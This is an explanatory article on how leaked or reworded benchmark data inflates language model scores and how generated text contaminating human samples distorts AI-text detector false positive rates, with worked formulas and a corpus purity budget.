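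## How much contamination changes a result

Readers can know that some test items leaked without knowing how much the leak changed the score. Researchers disagree about whether to accept a leak that has only a small effect. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call for a strict separation between training and test data, verified on open training data, and say that nobody has tried it. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, dispute the common assumption that a small leak makes a result invalid. The arithmetic supports tolerating some leakage for some measurements and allowing almost none for others.

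### The inflation rule

Suppose a model would score 70% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions with no leakage. Fifty of the questions were in its training data, and this raised its accuracy on those fifty from 70% to 90%. It gets ten more questions right and scores 71%. In general,

score inflation = exposed share × effect per exposed item

If 5% of the test items leaked and exposure raises accuracy on those items by 20 points, the overall score rises by 1 point. A model that gets 70% without help can gain at most 30 points on exposed items of typical difficulty, so a 5% leak can add at most 1.5 points to its score.

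Developers who can search their own training data sometimes estimate the inflation by subtracting the score on the clean items from the score on the whole benchmark. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) calls this difference the estimated performance gain, and argues that many developers have underestimated the impact of leakage because their searches missed exposed items. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) found text in the training data similar to 52% of the items in Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, with virtually no effect on the score. For HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, the same report estimated a gain of up to 14 points, according to Bordt and colleagues. But exposed items may be easier than the others, so researchers have to choose which items to leak if they want to measure the effect of exposure itself.

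### LeakScale

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) used 2,048 new families of tasks in Python and the database language SQL. Each task gives the model an arbitrary key and four values, any of which would produce a working program. A private list determines which value is right for that key. For example, a task might ask for all records above a threshold and offer 3, 5, 7 and 9 as possible thresholds. If the right value is 7, nothing in the task shows this, so a model that hasn't seen the list can only guess.

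Singh trained pairs of adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a model. One adapter in each pair learned the right values for half of the tasks, and the other learned those for the rest. Each task therefore had both an exposed and an unexposed model, so differences in task difficulty could not explain a gap between their scores. Unexposed models scored about 25%, the score expected from guessing.

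| Model and language | Gain on original task | Gain on reworded task | Gain with data fields renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

*Percentage points, from Singh. All twelve 95% intervals exclude zero.*

These figures are a poor guide to ordinary benchmarks. A model can often work out the answers to ordinary questions, so a leak helps only with the ones it would have missed. In LeakScale no model could work out the answers, which left 75 points of room for improvement. Each right value also appeared 64 times in training, 32 times in each of two formats. That would tend to make the gains unusually large, but Singh also ran the adapters at only 28% to 44% of full strength, which probably reduced the gains. The effect survived rewording, but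 this is less surprising than it looks, because the key stayed the same in every version and a model could look up the value without recognising the rest of the task.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, ran a similar experiment with ordinary questions. They trained four small models on 100 school maths problems from GSM8K and used another 100 to measure how the training affected problems it didn't include. Exposure raised accuracy by 25 points on average, with gains ranging from 12.5 to 46 points across the models. Part of the largest gain arose because training made that model worse at the problems left out. Its accuracy on them fell by 34 points in one run, and exposure partly protected the leaked problems from the same fall.

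### Repetition, model size and later training

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models from scratch on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. With up to ten copies, they scored about as badly as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. Larger models benefited more from the same number of copies.

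Even one copy usually made the models better at predicting the written solutions than any amount of clean training would, according to a fitted curve. An audit that uses token probabilities could therefore detect a leak that has hardly changed the score.

Fewer copies in the training data seem to be enough to raise scores on multiple-choice tests, perhaps because the model only has to pick the right option rather than reproduce a whole solution. Bordt and colleagues trained a model with 774 million parameters that scored 49.2% on questions absent from its training data, 64.8% on questions that appeared there four times and 96.1% on questions that appeared 144 times. They estimate that a single copy could add as much as 3 percentage points.

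Later training on fresh text can undo much of the effect of contamination. When Bordt and colleagues trained OLMo-7B, an open model, on four copies of four benchmarks partway through its training, its accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points. In a much smaller model, they could no longer detect the effect of even 144 copies after enough further training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated that experiment and also found substantial forgetting, but the effect of 144 copies remained statistically significant.

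The effect of contamination also depends on any further training by the developer and on the temperature the evaluator chooses, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Schaeffer and colleagues trained their models further on MATH's training problems. This improved predictions of the test solutions in models already trained on fewer than ten copies of the test, but worsened them in models trained on more, apparently because the new training overwrote memorised solutions. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for lightly contaminated ones.

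Later training can dilute the effect of leaked test data, so a single copy early in a long run may add almost nothing to a model's score, while a leak in the last stage keeps its full effect. Nobody has tested this at the size of the leading models, which may memorize more from each copy but also train on far more text.

### Reworded and similar training data

Developers can remove exact copies of a benchmark and still train on its content. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 13B on reworded versions of GSM8K's test questions. The model's score on the original questions rose from 28.7% to 95.3%, and a standard search for overlapping text did not catch the reworded ones. Because the researchers deliberately leaked the whole test, the result shows how much contamination rewording can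 hide, but not how much test material leaks by accident.

The newer experiments differ on whether training on a question's original wording also raises a model's score on a reworded version. In Schaeffer and colleagues' models, the entire gain disappeared on reworded questions. In Opoku and Banahene's, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 on rewordings the models had never seen. The most likely reason is that Schaeffer and colleagues' clean models solved almost none of the MATH problems, so they had little skill to apply to a reworded one, whereas Opoku and Banahene's could already do some school maths. An auditor who compared the scores of Opoku and Banahene's models on original and reworded questions would see only the 6-point difference and miss most of the inflation.

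Spiesberger and colleagues studied training data that resembles test items even less. They count a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, even when the two share no wording. They searched 1% of the first-stage training data for Olmo 3, an open model, and all of its later-stage training data. They found semantic duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of problems from the programming site CodeForces. Standard filters removed few of these duplicates.

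To measure the effect, they fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were semantic duplicates of half of MuSR, a reasoning test. Compared with clean training, this raised Olmo's accuracy by 16.9 points on that half and by 11.4 points on the other half, for which the models had seen no duplicates. The two Qwen models also gained 10 to 11 points on the other half. The inflation rule therefore needs a second term:

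score inflation = exposed share × effect on exposed items + unexposed share × effect on the rest

For Olmo, this gives 0.5 × 16.9 + 0.5 × 11.4, or about 14 points. The simple rule would give 8.5.

Spiesberger and colleagues call this a realistic dose because each duplicated item had four duplicates per 10,000 examples, the rate they estimated for MBPP. But MuSR had no natural duplicates in Olmo's data, and duplicating 125 items at once made 5% of the training set MuSR-like. Olmo's gap was also partly due to the cleanly trained model getting worse during training.

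Such gains may also not all be contamination. One MBPP task asks for a function that flattens a nested list, a routine programming exercise. In another experiment, training on duplicates of MBPP raised accuracy on HumanEval from 55% to 67%, which looks like learning to program. Developers can keep the test items themselves out of training, but removing everything equivalent to an easy item would also remove much of the ordinary practice material.

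*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tries to make models equally familiar with the task by giving each one practice on the benchmark before scoring it. After this practice, the model rankings on two maths tests agreed more closely. The practice should reduce the advantage of having already worked on similar problems, but probably can't cancel that of having memorised the answers.

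### Comparison with the gaps between models

If leakage doesn't affect the unexposed items, a 5% leak has these effects:

| Experiment | Effect per exposed item | Inflation with 5% exposed |
|---|---|---|
| LeakScale, smallest gain | 3.2 points | 0.2 points |
| LeakScale, largest gain | 10.7 points | 0.5 points |
| Bordt and colleagues, four copies | 15.6 points | 0.8 points |
| Opoku and Banahene, GSM8K | 25 points | 1.3 points |
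| Yang and colleagues, reworded GSM8K | 67 points | 3.3 points |

The gaps between leading models are often much larger. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports SWE-Bench Pro scores of 80.3% for Claude Fable 5, 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 58.6% for GPT-5.5. If exposure raises accuracy on an item by 25 points, leakage could account for an 11-point lead only if the share of the test leaked to the leader was 44 percentage points higher than the share leaked to its rival. The software company Vellum reproduces Anthropic's figures for a science benchmark, on which Claude Fable 5.1 scores 52.6% and the next three models score 29.0%, 24.7% and 22.4%. A leak could reverse the order of the last two, but so could chance, since each score has a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points.

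A leak that raises every model's score equally doesn't change the ranking. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, reanalysed the results that Dekoninck and colleagues had published for 47 models on four benchmarks. The rankings on the original and reworded questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Rewording can miss much of the inflation, so the comparison with newly written questions is more convincing. The correlation there was still 0.972. In a simulation, leakage had to give half of the models an advantage of about 16 points before the ranking changed much.

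That is good evidence about broad rankings of those models. It is weaker evidence about which of two close rivals is better, because the correlation comes mostly from large differences between weak and strong models. Exposure can also differ greatly between models. If ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had seen only the 96% of HumanEval that it recited, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base had seen only the 9% that it recited, and exposure raised accuracy on the exposed items by 25 points, ERNIE would gain about 22 points on DeepSeek. An evaluator who wants to tolerate leakage therefore needs to estimate each model's exposure rather than assume it is 5%.

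### Generated text in a human sample

A small amount of contamination does far more damage when an evaluator is measuring a detector's false positive rate. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and the sensitivity is 90%. She tests the detector on 10,000 supposedly human texts, of which 100, or 1%, are generated. The detector flags about 10 of the 9,900 human texts and 90 of the generated ones. She counts 100 false flags and reports a rate of 1%, ten times the true figure. In general,

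added error = contaminated share × (sensitivity − true rate)

To keep the added error below 0.01 percentage points, the contaminated share must be below 0.01 ÷ (90 − 0.1), or about 0.011%. That allows one generated text in 9,000.

The mistake also distorts estimates of prevalence. If the evaluator runs the same detector on a new collection in which 1% of the texts are generated, the detector again flags 1% of them. She subtracts her measured false positive rate of 1% and concludes that the collection contains no generated text.

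Random checks can't easily certify a sample as this pure. Even if she traced 27,000 texts to their authors and found none generated, she could only just put the contaminated share below 0.011% with 95% confidence. She could instead trace only the texts that the detector flags, since the others hardly affect the result. In the sample of 10,000, that would mean tracing 100 texts. She must judge them by drafts, dates or other records, because removing every text the detector flagged would guarantee a false positive rate of zero.

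A low measured false positive rate also limits how much contamination can have distorted it, because contamination raises the rate whenever the detector flags generated text more often than human text. For example, if the two old web pages that Pangram 4 flagged for Visokay and colleagues were generated, its actual false positive rate would be below the measured 0.01%.

### Purity for different measurements

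The same reasoning applies to any average:

error = contaminated share × (average in contaminated part − average in clean part)

The most contamination that an evaluator can accept is therefore the error she can tolerate divided by that difference.

| Quantity | Clean part | Contaminated part | Acceptable error | Most contamination allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentence length | 20 words | 22 words | 0.1 words | 5% |
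| A model's accuracy | 70% | 95% | 0.5 points | 2% |
| False positive rate of a poor detector | 5% | 90% | 0.5 points | 0.6% |
| Relative frequency of "notably" | 1 | 27 | 0.01 | 0.04% |
| False positive rate of a good detector | 0.1% | 90% | 0.01 points | 0.01% |

*Illustrative values, except the ratio for "notably", which comes from a comparison of AI-edited and human text.*

A corpus with 1% contamination is thus clean enough for measuring sentence length but would make "notably" look 26% more common than it is.

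### A purity budget

A corpus builder can add up the possible contamination from each source, as the LZ physicists did for radioactivity. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 texts: 9,000 news articles that an archive stored before 2019, 700 old letters transcribed from paper, and 300 essays from supervised sessions in 2026. A budget for generated text might look like this:

| Source of contamination | Evidence | Upper limit |
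|---|---|---|
| Articles with wrong dates | A second archive's records confirm a random 3,000 | 7 texts |
| Later text on old pages | Staff compare a random 3,000 with printed editions and find no additions | 7 texts |
| Letters that software reworded | Staff compare a random 300 with the originals and find no rewording | 5 texts |
| Essays written with hidden help | Supervisors' notes and drafts show none, but the limit is a judgement | 3 texts |
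| Changes during cleaning and merging | Every final text matches the fingerprint of its approved version | 0 texts |
| **Total** | | **22 texts, or 0.22%** |

The first three limits allow for errors that the checks missed by chance. If eight of the 9,000 dates were wrong, a random check of 3,000 would miss all eight only about 4% of the time, or (2/3)^8. With seven wrong dates the chance is 6%, so seven is the highest number still plausible at the usual 95% standard. The budget also counts every misdated article as machine-written, though many would be human-written.

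The budget shows where more work would help. The letters make up 7% of the corpus but nearly a quarter of the limit, and staff could remove their entry in the budget by checking the other 400 letters. Reading more articles would not help with the essays, for which the builder has no measurement.

With 0.22% contamination, the corpus is good enough to measure a false positive rate of 5%, since contamination could add at most 0.2 points. But contamination could triple a rate of 0.1%, so to measure a rate that low, the builder has to trace the flagged texts. Suppose a detector flags 12 of 10,000 texts and she finds that one contains a news summary generated in 2024. She removes it and reports 11 false flags in 9,999 texts, or 0.11%.

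Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 380,000 human texts. With only 10,000, chance alone leaves a 95% interval of about 0.05% to 0.2%, so reducing contamination from 0.01% to zero would make no noticeable difference. Reducing it from 1% to 0.01% would remove an error nine times the rate being measured.
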